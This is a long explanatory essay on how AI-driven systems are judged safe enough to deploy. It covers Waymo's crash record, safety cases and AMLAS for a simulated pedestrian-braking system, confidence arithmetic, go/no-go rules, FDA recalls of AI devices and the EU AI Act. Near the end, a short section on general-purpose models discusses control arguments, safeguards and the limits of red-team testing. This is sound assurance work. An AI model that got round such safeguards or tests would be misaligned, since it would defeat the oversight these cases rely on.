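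A harder objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. The age of the cars does not seem to explain much of the difference. An earlier insurance study over 25 million miles found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models. Nobody has a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The average driver is the right comparison for deciding whether Waymo reduces injuries on today's roads, but a careful professional is a better one for deciding whether it drives as well as it should.

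The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar result for injuries in a separate analysis. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, the reduction was 68%, but this average is a poor forecast for a new city because results varied widely between cities. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin, where there were few data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

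Crash counts also leave out some dangers. Streetsblog USA (2026) cites Waymos that passed school buses or blocked emergency vehicles. If a stopped robotaxi delays an ambulance, someone may die even though there was no collision.

### What the record shows about deaths

Zipper (2026) argues in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question remains open. He is still right about deaths, but his view is now too sceptical about injuries in the cities where Waymo operates.

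At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. This is only a rough guide, because the national figure includes motorways and country roads. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, but it had three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal. If one was fatal, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have one fatal crash or none over the same distance about 20% of the time. If all three were fatal, Waymo would look no better than the national rate.

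With so few events, one crash can determine the conclusion. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) discusses a report that Waymos are more dangerous than New York's ride-hail drivers. One of the three crashes in the report's statistical case happened in San Francisco, when a human driver hit a line of stopped cars at 98 miles per hour. The impact killed a person in one car and pushed that car into an empty Waymo. Counting crashes regardless of fault is fair when there are hundreds of them, because such accidents happen to human drivers too, but three crashes are too few to support a conclusion this way.

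Simulation provides some indirect evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars would prevent many deaths caused by human mistakes. But the reconstructions include only crashes that humans had, so they cannot show whether a robotaxi might cause deaths in new ways, such as by dragging a pedestrian after a collision.

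### When the methods disagree

The two Kenyan studies disagree about how much AI Consult helps, depending on whether help is measured by ratings of records or by patients' health. All 36 clinicians who answered a survey said the tool improved their care. The trial of treatment failures should carry the most weight in judging whether the tool makes patients healthier, because it measured something close to that. It rules out a very large benefit but not a modest one. The ratings are still good evidence for the narrower claim that the tool helps clinicians keep better records and make more appropriate plans.

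A measure closer to real harm can be less informative when the events it counts are rare. Deaths matter more than injuries, but Waymo's 183 injury crashes give a much better estimate of its injury rate than its three serious crashes give of its death rate. Until Waymo has driven more miles, the injury record and the simulated fatal crashes are better guides than the count of deaths, although neither can replace it.

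The order can also reverse when the evidence comes from older software. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions of its software. A new version has no record of its own, so before its release, simulation and track tests have to provide most of the evidence. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) distinguishes between the safety a company predicts before release and the safety it observes afterwards. A company can test its prediction methods by comparing the two. If simulation predicted 20 injury crashes for the last version and 40 occurred, engineers should distrust a prediction of 20 for the next one.

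Engineers should treat evidence of a specific danger differently from evidence of a low average accident rate. Suppose a simulation shows that a new version of the driving software pulls over with a pedestrian trapped under the car. Millions of safe miles do not contradict this, because the situation may never have arisen in them. Engineers should first try to reproduce the event on a track with a dummy, in case the simulator is wrong. If the car does the same thing there, they should fix it before release, however good the fleet's record is.

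## How are separate results combined into one argument?

The makers of a driving system can have thousands of results, from single-image tests to fleet records. To judge them together, they need an argument that connects all the results to one claim. This argument is usually an assurance case, called a safety case when the claim is about safety. Averaging the results would make little sense, because a pedestrian's safety depends on both detection and braking, and a good detection rate does not compensate for late braking.

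### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case starts with a top claim, such as "the car's emergency braking is acceptably safe". That claim is too vague to test, so engineers keep breaking it into more specific sub-claims until evidence can support each one directly. At each step, they explain why the sub-claims are enough to establish the claim above them. They also record the context, such as the operating conditions, and the assumptions, which are claims they accept without support.

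Engineers usually draw the case as a diagram. Goal Structuring Notation has separate symbols for claims, strategies, evidence, context, assumptions and justifications, while Claims, Arguments, Evidence has three main elements, the three in its name. In templates written at the consultancy Adelard for Britain's defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) attach a "side claim" to each step to justify it. For example, if engineers split "the detector works at all permitted times" into day and night, the side claim is that day and night cover every permitted time. Engineers who have to defend that claim may notice that nobody tested at dusk.

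The templates also call for a separate claim that each piece of evidence is trustworthy. A signed test record belongs under that claim.

### A small case for a pedestrian detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine learning in SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. Radar detects objects that the car would hit within four seconds, and a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then rejects images unlike the training data, to stop the car from braking for a traffic cone. If the image passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

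In a simplified version of the case, the top claim is that SMIRK starts braking if and only if the car is about to hit a pedestrian. The context is a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h. Anyone who wanted to use the results in a real car would mainly have to assume that the simulator resembles a real road. The results below come from the final tests, with the safety cage switched on where it affects them.

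| Sub-claim | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The component finds pedestrians within 80 metres | At least 93% | 94.4% |
| It seldom misses pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7% of images | 3.2% |
| It seldom detects pedestrians who are not there | At most 0.1% of images | 0.015% |
| Misses seldom come together | No more than one miss in five consecutive images, in 99% of sequences | 97.7% of sequences |
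| It locates pedestrians accurately | Within 50 cm | Largest error 12.8 cm |
| It is fast enough | 10 images per second | Slowest image took 52 milliseconds |
| The assembled system brakes for pedestrians and nothing else | Correct response in 38 scenarios | Braked in all 25 with a pedestrian and none of the 13 with other objects |

A change that helps satisfy one sub-claim can undermine another. Without the safety cage, the network missed only 0.18% of pedestrians within 50 metres, but it made too many false detections. The cage cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but it also rejected 2,762 correct detections, a drawback that the false-detection count alone would not show.

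Comparing each result with its requirement also reveals a failure. The fourth sub-claim requires 99% of sequences to pass, but only 97.7% did. Borg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the component met every requirement, because their test report allows 3% of sequences to fail, while the written requirement allows 1%. This may be a writing error, but someone has to find out which limit is correct before the case can rely on it.

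The last row has a different weakness. In two of the 25 pedestrian scenarios, SMIRK passed even though the car hit the pedestrian, because the requirement is only that braking starts. In one of them, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car, which started at 16 metres per second, hit them at 15.99. By a rough calculation, a car that immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared would have slowed to about 6 metres per second by then. The top claim is therefore true of a run in which braking did almost nothing, and an assessor should ask why.

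### The six stages of AMLAS

SMIRK's case follows AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine learning components. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a car that has to recognise stop signs.

| Stage | What it produces | In the stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, in terms that do not depend on machine learning | Detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames |
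| 2. Requirements | Requirements that developers can train and test a model against, with a check that they preserve the original intent | A mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
| 3. Data | Separate data sets for development, internal testing and verification, with evidence that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Remove German signs that do not appear on British roads, and add artificial images of heavy rain |
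| 4. Learning | A model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | Choose the candidate with the best balance of missed and false signs |
| 5. Verification | Results from data that the developers have not used | Find how much fog makes the model fail |
| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions about the finished system, and integration test results | Repeat the tests after compressing the model for the car's computer |

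Each stage also produces part of the argument. AMLAS provides an argument pattern with blanks, which the engineers fill in with their own claims and evidence. They repeat stages as necessary. For example, if the model fails in fog at stage 5, the team may go back to get more data.

The main rule of AMLAS is that evidence must address safety requirements, not the model's performance as such. A detection rate of 95% is evidence of safety only if someone has shown why 95% is enough for the particular car, distance and speed. Errors also count only if they could contribute to a hazard. A general accuracy score would have included all 512 false detections that SMIRK's detector made in its tests with a child, but 507 of them were more than 80 metres away, where its requirements do not apply.

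The stop-sign example shows how hard it is to keep to this rule. Mean average precision combines missed signs, false detections and position errors in one score. A detector that made no false detections and found 92% of the signs would score about 0.92 and pass, although the safety requirement is 95%. Paterson and colleagues ask developers to show that the score guarantees the original requirements, but separate limits on the three kinds of error would be easier to defend.

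In Stage 5, verification data should contain an unusually large share of difficult cases to help find faults, but engineers then have to weight the results before they estimate a failure rate in service. Burton argues that measured failure rates are typically not enough on their own. He recommends combining them with tests that target particular weaknesses of the model and with evidence on how well later processing catches its errors.

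AMLAS covers only the machine learning component, and mainly models that learn from labelled examples. Hawkins and colleagues warn against using it without standards for the wider system, because it starts from safety requirements already set for that system. If nobody had identified false braking as a hazard, a team could complete all six stages without testing for it.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason why an argument might fail. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the support for it. A recording of SMIRK driving past a pedestrian without braking would rebut the claim that it always brakes. Evidence that some test images were also in the training data would undercut the claim that the network finds 94.4% of pedestrians, although the claim might still be true.

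Adelard's templates list common defeaters for a sensor that uses machine learning and suggest responses. Several of them apply to SMIRK.

| Defeater | How it applies to SMIRK | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| The trials leave out critical situations | The 25 pedestrian scenarios stand for 2,430 combinations | Study which cases are difficult, and recreate faults from past incidents |
| The simulation is not realistic enough | Every pedestrian has the same radar signature | Use simulators of differing detail, and run trials on the doubtful points |
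| The data lack variety | The final image tests used three human figures | Add more varied data |
| The measure does not capture safety | A test can pass although the car hits someone | Justify the link between the measure and safety |
| Performance measures are hard to combine | Some results count images and others count whole scenarios | Further research |

Engineers can respond to a defeater (a reason to doubt a claim in the argument) by adding evidence, changing the system or narrowing the claim. If they can do none of these and can only recommend further research, the people who decide on deployment should know that the doubt remains.

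SMIRK's published results contain another defeater. One requirement is that the component detects pedestrians whatever their appearance. The three figures in the final image tests were a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. Within 50 metres, the safety cage rejected 13 correct detections of the woman, 203 of the child and 2,546 of the construction worker. These counts imply that the component missed about 9% of the images of the construction worker at that range, which is above the 7% limit, although the average miss rate for all three figures is 3.2%.

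Borg and colleagues checked one group separately, choosing children as the most troublesome, and found that the component met its limits. The other problem probably arose because no construction worker appeared in the training data, so the cage rejected one as unfamiliar. The cage worked as intended, but road workers are among the people a car on a country road is most likely to meet.

### Putting a number on confidence

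Suppose that a top claim depends on ten sub-claims, all of which must be true, and that the assessors are 95% confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, the assessors can multiply:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

Someone who is 95% confident in each of ten independent sub-claims should be only about 60% confident in a top claim that needs all ten to be true. If they do not know how the sub-claims depend on each other, they can add up the doubts instead. Ten doubts of 5% make 50%, so their confidence should be at least 50%. It would be exactly 50% if no two sub-claims could be false at the same time. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building assurance cases, multiplies the confidence levels of independent claims and describes the sum of doubts as sound but often very conservative.

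| Confidence in each of ten claims | All ten true, if independent | Lowest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0% |
| 95% | 60% | 50% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 95% |

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried both calculations on part of a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, far fewer than a complete case would have, yet 95% confidence overall required about 99.3% confidence in each. The researchers expect such levels to be very hard to reach, particularly for judgements about the future.

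Dependence can also help. If all ten sub-claims rest on the same simulator, they may tend to be true or false together, and confidence in the whole could be as high as 95%. Dependence hurts when engineers offer two alternative arguments for one claim. Two independent arguments that each justify 90% confidence give 99% together, since both would have to fail. If both rely on the same simulator, the second may add almost nothing. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) therefore has different rules for combining independent and dependent evidence. It uses subjective logic, which records uncertainty separately from belief and disbelief and so distinguishes missing evidence from conflicting evidence.

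Confidence in a safety claim is separate from the chance of an accident, so 60% confidence does not mean a 40% chance of an accident. Barrett and colleagues compare this to the difference between a forecaster's reliability and the chance of rain in the forecast. A team might be 60% confident that a component misses at most 2 signs in 10,000. If that claim is false, the component may miss 3 or 3,000 signs in 10,000, and the confidence figure does not show which.

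### Should anyone use these numbers?

Barrett and colleagues think numerical confidence can show a developer which doubts matter most and help to decide when enough work has been done. In their own trial, they found credible numbers hard to produce, but they think the attempt leads to better safety cases.

The main argument against the confidence numbers is that most of them are opinions. Few people could explain why they are 99% confident in a claim about training data rather than 95%, yet that difference moves the overall result from 60% to 90%. A statistical test may support a sub-claim about a failure rate, but multiplying the test's 95% by an engineer's opinion treats a test result and a personal judgment as the same kind of number.

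Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts and estimate the probabilities, to make the opinions less arbitrary. This procedure is easier for others to repeat than one with a human panel. However, language models with similar training may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that an estimate is right.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes an alternative that counts doubts, called defeaters, without assigning probabilities to them. A team that has identified ten defeaters and resolved nine reports "nine out of ten". This avoids false precision, but it gives a typing error the same weight as an unrealistic simulator. A team could also improve its score by listing trivial doubts and resolving them.

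*Assurance 2.0* suggests what may be the most sensible use of the numbers. Assessors enter deliberately exaggerated values, such as 95% for high confidence and 5% for low, and see which sub-claims change the result most. They can then look for better evidence on those sub-claims, without having to believe the final percentage. Giving an executive a figure of 60% as though someone had measured it would be much harder to justify.

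### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

The people who write an assurance case must give reasons to believe that a system is safe, and they usually want to release it. This encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses Greenblatt, a critic of safety cases for AI, who warns of their bad "epistemic effects" and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence.

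The usual reply is to make specific people responsible for finding defeaters. Barrett and colleagues recommend that these people come from outside the company. Another proposal is to commission a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, and to read it alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. These objections support keeping safety cases, but they count only weakly against having an opponent argue the other side. For example, someone whose job was to show that SMIRK is unsafe would probably have looked at the construction worker.

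A second danger is that the case becomes a paper exercise. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod Review of 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had been a paperwork exercise, undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

Feakins and colleagues accept that this happens and call the result "paper safety". They propose starting the case when development starts, so that its findings can still change the design. Findings changed the design of SMIRK at least once. Tests showed that the safety cage could not reliably tell people from cylinders at very short range, so the engineers stopped using it for objects closer than 10 metres. But a company can start early and still ignore what it finds, whatever notation it uses.

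The hardest objection to answer is that little direct evidence shows assurance cases reduce accidents. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) calls the question inconclusive and cites two reasons from Sujan and Habli. Safety cases are most common in industries where accidents are severe but rare, so there are too few accidents to compare. Industries also develop safety cases in widely different ways, which makes it hard to say what a study would be testing.

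Even if these reasons explain the lack of evidence, the evidence is still lacking. Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, but it has also had inspectors, strict design rules and trained operators, so we cannot tell from its record which of these mattered. A smaller question, whether the argument in an assurance case helps reviewers find faults, would be easier to study. Researchers could plant known faults in a set of projects, give some reviewers an assurance case and others the same evidence without the argument, and count how many faults each group finds.

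Until someone does this, the best reason to write an assurance case is only that it lets another person check the requirement, the result and the reasoning. Readers can see the conflict between SMIRK's two limits because its developers published all three.

### General-purpose models

Engineers can list most of what a pedestrian detector must do, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers discover such a model's abilities only after training, and that many of its tasks have no agreed right answer. They offer templates for these models, including one for an argument that compares the system with whatever it replaces. This avoids the need for a complete specification, but often nobody has shown that the older system was safe.

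An argument can also start from possible harms instead of requirements. Barrett and colleagues use a published template whose top claim is that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One sub-claim is that the model would not significantly help attackers with conventional attacks, even without safeguards. The other is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. This is an inability argument, because it rests on what the model cannot do. If the model does have the dangerous ability, its developer needs to argue that safeguards will prevent the harm (a control argument) or that the model will not cause it (a trustworthiness argument).

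Inability arguments, which claim that a model is safe because it cannot cause harm, stop working as models improve. They also rely on failed attempts as evidence. If testers could not get a model to break into a computer, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have lacked the right prompt or tools. This doubt is hard to remove because nobody can try every prompt. These arguments also cover only the harms that someone thought of.

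Feakins and colleagues find that work on such cases uses the name "safety case" but leaves out much of the practice. In one published case, the claim that a model poses no risk of new cyberattacks rests directly on test evidence, with no argument to explain why that evidence is enough. They also object that most of these cases are begun when the model is finished, and base the claim that it is safe on testers having found nothing wrong. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, and that testing it by firing birds into it is only one step in showing this.

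Their first criticism is clearly right. The comparison with engines is less convincing, because engineers can predict much of an engine's behaviour from its design, whereas developers often cannot predict which abilities a training run will produce. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence for a general-purpose model than for an engine, and the argument has to rely more on tests of the finished model. Starting early still has a practical advantage, because a developer can remove material about biological weapons from the data before training. After training, it can retrain the model, add safeguards or withhold it, but it has already paid for the training.

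A firm may change its model without telling the companies that build products on it. Lee and colleagues propose connecting the claims in a safety case to live measurements, so that the case changes along with the system. This would reveal a fall in a score that the case already tracks. But if an update gave the model an ability that none of the claims mention, every measurement could stay within its limits and the change could go unnoticed.

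## How is the go or no-go decision made, and by whom?

Suppose a hospital is considering software that clears normal chest X-rays so that no radiologist has to read them. A correct answer saves a few minutes of a radiologist's time. A wrong answer leaves a disease untreated, and the hospital judges that this does 1,000 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, the expected gain per X-ray is

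(1 − p) · 1 − p · 1,000.

This is positive only if p is below 1 in 1,001, so the hospital should use the software if it is wrong less than about once in 1,000 X-rays.

### Same results, opposite decisions

The hospital tests the software on 1,000 X-rays and finds no wrong answers. Whether this is good enough depends on how the hospital estimates p.

The hospital could use a Bayesian average. With a uniform prior, which treats every error rate as equally plausible before the test, the estimate after 1,000 X-rays without an error is 1/(1,000 + 2), or 1 in 1,002. This is just below the limit, so the hospital should go ahead. With one fewer X-ray, the estimate would have been exactly at the limit.

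The hospital could instead use the 95% upper confidence bound, which is 3 in 1,000, three times the limit. It would then have to wait until it had about 3,000 clean results.

| Rule | Estimate after 1,000 clean trials | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average, starting from a uniform prior | 1 in 1,002 | Go |
| Average, starting from the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to very low and very high rates | 1 in 2,002 | Go |
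| 95% upper bound | 3 in 1,000 | No-go |

The rules differ in how they treat the uncertainty that remains after testing, so more careful testing would not settle which one to use. The argument for the average is that expected harm rises in proportion to p, so someone who accepts the prior and the values assigned to the outcomes needs only the average p to find the better choice. The factor of 1,000 already accounts for how bad an error is. The 95% bound adds more caution, and its level is a convention unrelated to that harm.

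But the decision to go ahead is fragile, because under the same uniform prior there is a 37% chance that the true error rate is above the limit. The prior is also hard to defend, since it implies a 50% chance, before any test, that the software is wrong on more than half of all X-rays. The Jeffreys prior is just as standard and halves the estimate. The bound needs no prior, so a team that wants to go ahead has one less number it can adjust to get that result. The average seems the better rule when the people deciding can defend their prior and will bear the consequences themselves, but the bound is easier to justify to patients who had no say in the prior or the decision.

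### Going ahead within limits

The hospital could also use the software on up to 2,000 more X-rays, stopping at the first error. Under the uniform prior, the chance that the next k answers are all correct is 1,001/(1,001 + k), so the chance of at least one error in 2,000 is about two in three. If the hospital used the software on all 2,000 despite any errors, it should expect about two errors and a gain worth only two correct answers. Stopping at the first error would raise the expected gain to about 430 correct answers, because bad software tends to fail early and be withdrawn after little use, while good software stays in use.

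This calculation assumes that the hospital notices an error immediately. A missed tumour might not be discovered for a year, so a radiologist would have to keep reading the same X-rays during the trial period, and the software would save no time at first. The hospital must also be able to tolerate one error and to switch the software off.

### Strict gates and overall judgement

Real decisions involve many requirements, and under strict gates, failing any one of them means no-go. This rule makes the decision easy to check and hard to change under pressure, but it also rejects some good systems by chance. A system with a 95% chance of passing each of twelve independent tests passes all twelve only 54% of the time. A team that knows this may ask for easier pass marks, which would defeat the purpose of the gates.

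With overall judgement, reviewers can weigh a narrow failure against the rest of the evidence. SMIRK, the simulated braking system, met its limit on clustered misses in 97.7% of sequences, short of the 99% in its written requirement. A strict gate would have stopped it, but a reviewer could argue that the shortfall was small and the other results were good. That argument may be correct, but it applies to almost any shortfall and is most tempting just before a launch.

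A sensible compromise is to have gates for the few failures that nothing else can make up for, and to use judgement for the rest. Anyone who overrides a gate should have to give a signed, written reason.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo relies mainly on overall judgement. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company decides whether a new version of its driving system is ready. Industry standards and US law define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Reviewers use twelve criteria to judge whether the residual risk, which remains after all safety measures, is acceptable.

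| Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and dealt with each cause that exceeds its risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit each weakness, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Which requirements the system has not passed, and how risky those gaps are |
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver |
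| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | How often the car follows traffic rules, in test scenarios and on the road |
| Vulnerable road users | Notable events that involve pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
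| High-severity assessment | Foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones still turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Bugs, each judged by its worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Risks that remain above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Whether the company can spot new dangers in service and suspend operations |

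Some criteria, such as impeded progress, cover dangers that crash counts leave out.

In collision avoidance testing, reviewers grade scenarios in groups, so good results in some can offset bad results in others. A car could pass by avoiding ten crashes that the reference driver would have had, even if it had one that the driver would have avoided. The criteria on severe situations and bugs make up for this averaging by having reviewers consider dangers individually. A fault like the one that made a Cruise robotaxi drag a pedestrian would barely change a predicted crash rate, but it should stand out when reviewers judge it by its worst plausible outcome.

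At least four of the twelve, including system safety and risk management, mainly concern whether staff have done certain work thoroughly. They are useful because tests cannot reveal every hazard.

Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can currently combine all these risks into one number, so the final assessment is qualitative. They also write that "no formal gating prioritization currently exists" across the criteria, and that an unacceptable level of risk seldom shows up as a single failed indicator. Still, a single event has blocked an entire deployment in the past, so one bad enough result can lead to a no-go decision.

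New criteria start as background information and become part of the formal review only after a trial period. This prevents an untested measure from stopping a release, but a measure of a newly discovered danger may have little influence on the decision at first.

### Who decides at Waymo, and what they approve

Approval passes through three levels:

1. Each evaluation method has an owner, who proposes targets and writes a report on the version under review.
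2. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff examines the reports and drafts a recommendation.
3. The Safety Board approves the targets beforehand and later decides on the release.

Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation, but the paper does not include them. Favarò and colleagues argue that the industry and its regulators should first agree on what to measure and then set minimum benchmarks together. That order is reasonable for writing a common standard, but it does not explain why a company that already has targets should keep them private. Readers can see what Waymo examines but not how strict its targets are, because the published criteria would fit both a target of "no worse than human drivers" and one of "80% fewer injuries than human drivers".

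The Safety Board also decides how the company may use the new version. It can exclude conditions in which confidence is low, such as dense fog. It can release the version to part of the fleet first and compare its behaviour with the predictions. It can also cap the mileage and divide the miles between cities according to how well the company understands each one. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, software updates that affect safety, new areas and new vehicle models all go through the same analysis.

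A mileage limit works much like the hospital's 2,000 X-rays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers predict 0.4 injury crashes per million miles but cannot rule out a rate of 2. If the board allows 500,000 miles, it should expect at most about one injury crash even if the worse figure is right, and it can then decide again with better information. The limit reduces the total harm but not the risk per mile or the danger to a pedestrian who crosses in front of one of the cars, so the board still needs a reason to think that the rate is acceptable.

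### Approving one's own product

Waymo employs everyone in its three levels, the safety experts who write its safety case, and the additional reviewer who checks their work for bias. The experts did not develop the methods they examine. These arrangements can catch honest mistakes, but they protect less against a shared interest in launching on time.

The hospital's formula shows how much this interest could matter. Suppose each success brings 1 unit of benefit, all of it to the company, and each failure does 1,000 units of harm. The company bears 100 of those units, through compensation and lost business, and the victims bear the rest. The company then gains from any system with a failure rate below 1 in 101, but society as a whole gains only if the rate is below 1 in 1,001. The company could calculate honestly and still accept a failure rate about ten times too high.

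There are still good reasons to involve the company. Its engineers know the system best, and a serious accident could destroy the business. Outside authorities can also be too cautious, because the public tends to blame them for accidents in products they approved but rarely for harm that a delayed product would have prevented. The patient with chest pain in Penda's silent trial may have suffered such harm.

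The strongest arrangement would probably let the company do most of the testing but give an outsider control of the targets the system must meet. If a regulator set Waymo's targets, or at least saw them before the results came in, Waymo could not quietly relax them. The outsider would also need enough access to check that the company's reports are complete.

### Medical devices in the United States

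The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices, including those that use AI. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* describes two of its review routes. A novel device can go through De Novo review, in which the company has to show independently that the device is safe and effective. The most common route for AI devices is 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This route does not require a prospective test, which follows new patients from the start.

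Comparison with an existing product saves effort when the older product has a good record. But the older product may itself have entered the market by comparison with a third, and there may be little clinical evidence anywhere in the chain. Small losses can also add up. If each new device could find 2 percentage points fewer cases than its predecessor and still count as equivalent, detection could fall from 90% to 80% over five generations without any device failing its comparison.

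If weak evidence lets faulty devices through, those devices should have more problems after clearance. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for this pattern among 950 AI devices that the FDA had cleared. By November 2024, 60 of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled at least once. There were 182 recalls in total, 109 of them for wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share reported for all 510(k) devices.

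Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall as devices with it (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). Clinical validation here included tests on existing patient data as well as prospective trials. If 4% of the devices with reported validation had a recall, this odds ratio would mean that about 10% of the others did.

This is an association, and missing validation may not be the cause. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch faster. A simpler explanation is that large companies sell more devices, so more people can notice a fault. The analysis adjusted for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for how many devices were in use. Recalls are also an imperfect sign of danger, because a company that doesn't look for faults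 may not recall a dangerous device.

A second study found a similar difference in the raw figures but a weaker one after adjustment. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Devices with a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
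| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Part of this gap probably reflects the kind of product. Devices that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone. After adjusting for this and many other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device with no reported safety problems had a 4.9% chance of a recall within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7% chance with one. The uncertainty intervals for the two estimates overlap almost completely.

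The adjusted figures may understate the benefit of clinical testing, because the statistical model also adjusts for problems that people reported after the device went on sale. If a lack of testing lets through a fault that leads to a recall, adjusting for the fault removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. The two studies also drew on largely the same FDA list, so their agreement on the raw difference is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be.

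Together, the studies give moderate support for requiring more clinical evidence, and they suggest that it should cover how clinicians use the device. Among the recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, the most common reported problem was that people did not use the device as its maker expected (12 devices), just ahead of software faults (11) and unexpected output (10). Watching clinicians work with the device might reveal problems of use, which testing the model on stored images would not.

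Lee and colleagues propose either prospective testing before clearance or clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. An expiring clearance would let a useful device reach patients early and make the company responsible for producing the missing evidence. It would work only if the FDA were willing to remove a device that hospitals had come to rely on.

### Aviation and the EU AI Act

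Aviation authorities decide how much evidence to require based on how severe the effects of a failure would be, rather than by comparison with an earlier product. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency will at first accept learned components only at the less critical levels, and will require evidence about the learning process as well as the finished model. Its rules are still proposals.

The EU's AI Act covers many more products. It applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for certain sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring, and AI safety components in products that other EU laws already regulate. Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, and test against measures and thresholds they define in advance. The thresholds must be appropriate to the system's purpose, but the Act does not specify them.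 For most of the listed purposes, the maker also assesses its own compliance.

These requirements do not apply yet. EU lawmakers postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems on the list of sensitive purposes |
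| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws regulate |

A company that follows the standards can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on how a company manages quality, and were still working on the rest. A company that wants to know how much testing is enough therefore has little official guidance so far.

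Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mostly gained time. That time is useful if the standards arrive, but otherwise companies would face the same vague requirements in December 2027.

### Capability thresholds for general-purpose models

The developer of a general-purpose model has no complete list of requirements to check. Leading developers instead test for a few dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They set a capability threshold in advance, which is the level of ability above which they will take stronger precautions. When they release a model, they usually publish a report that describes the test results and the safeguards.

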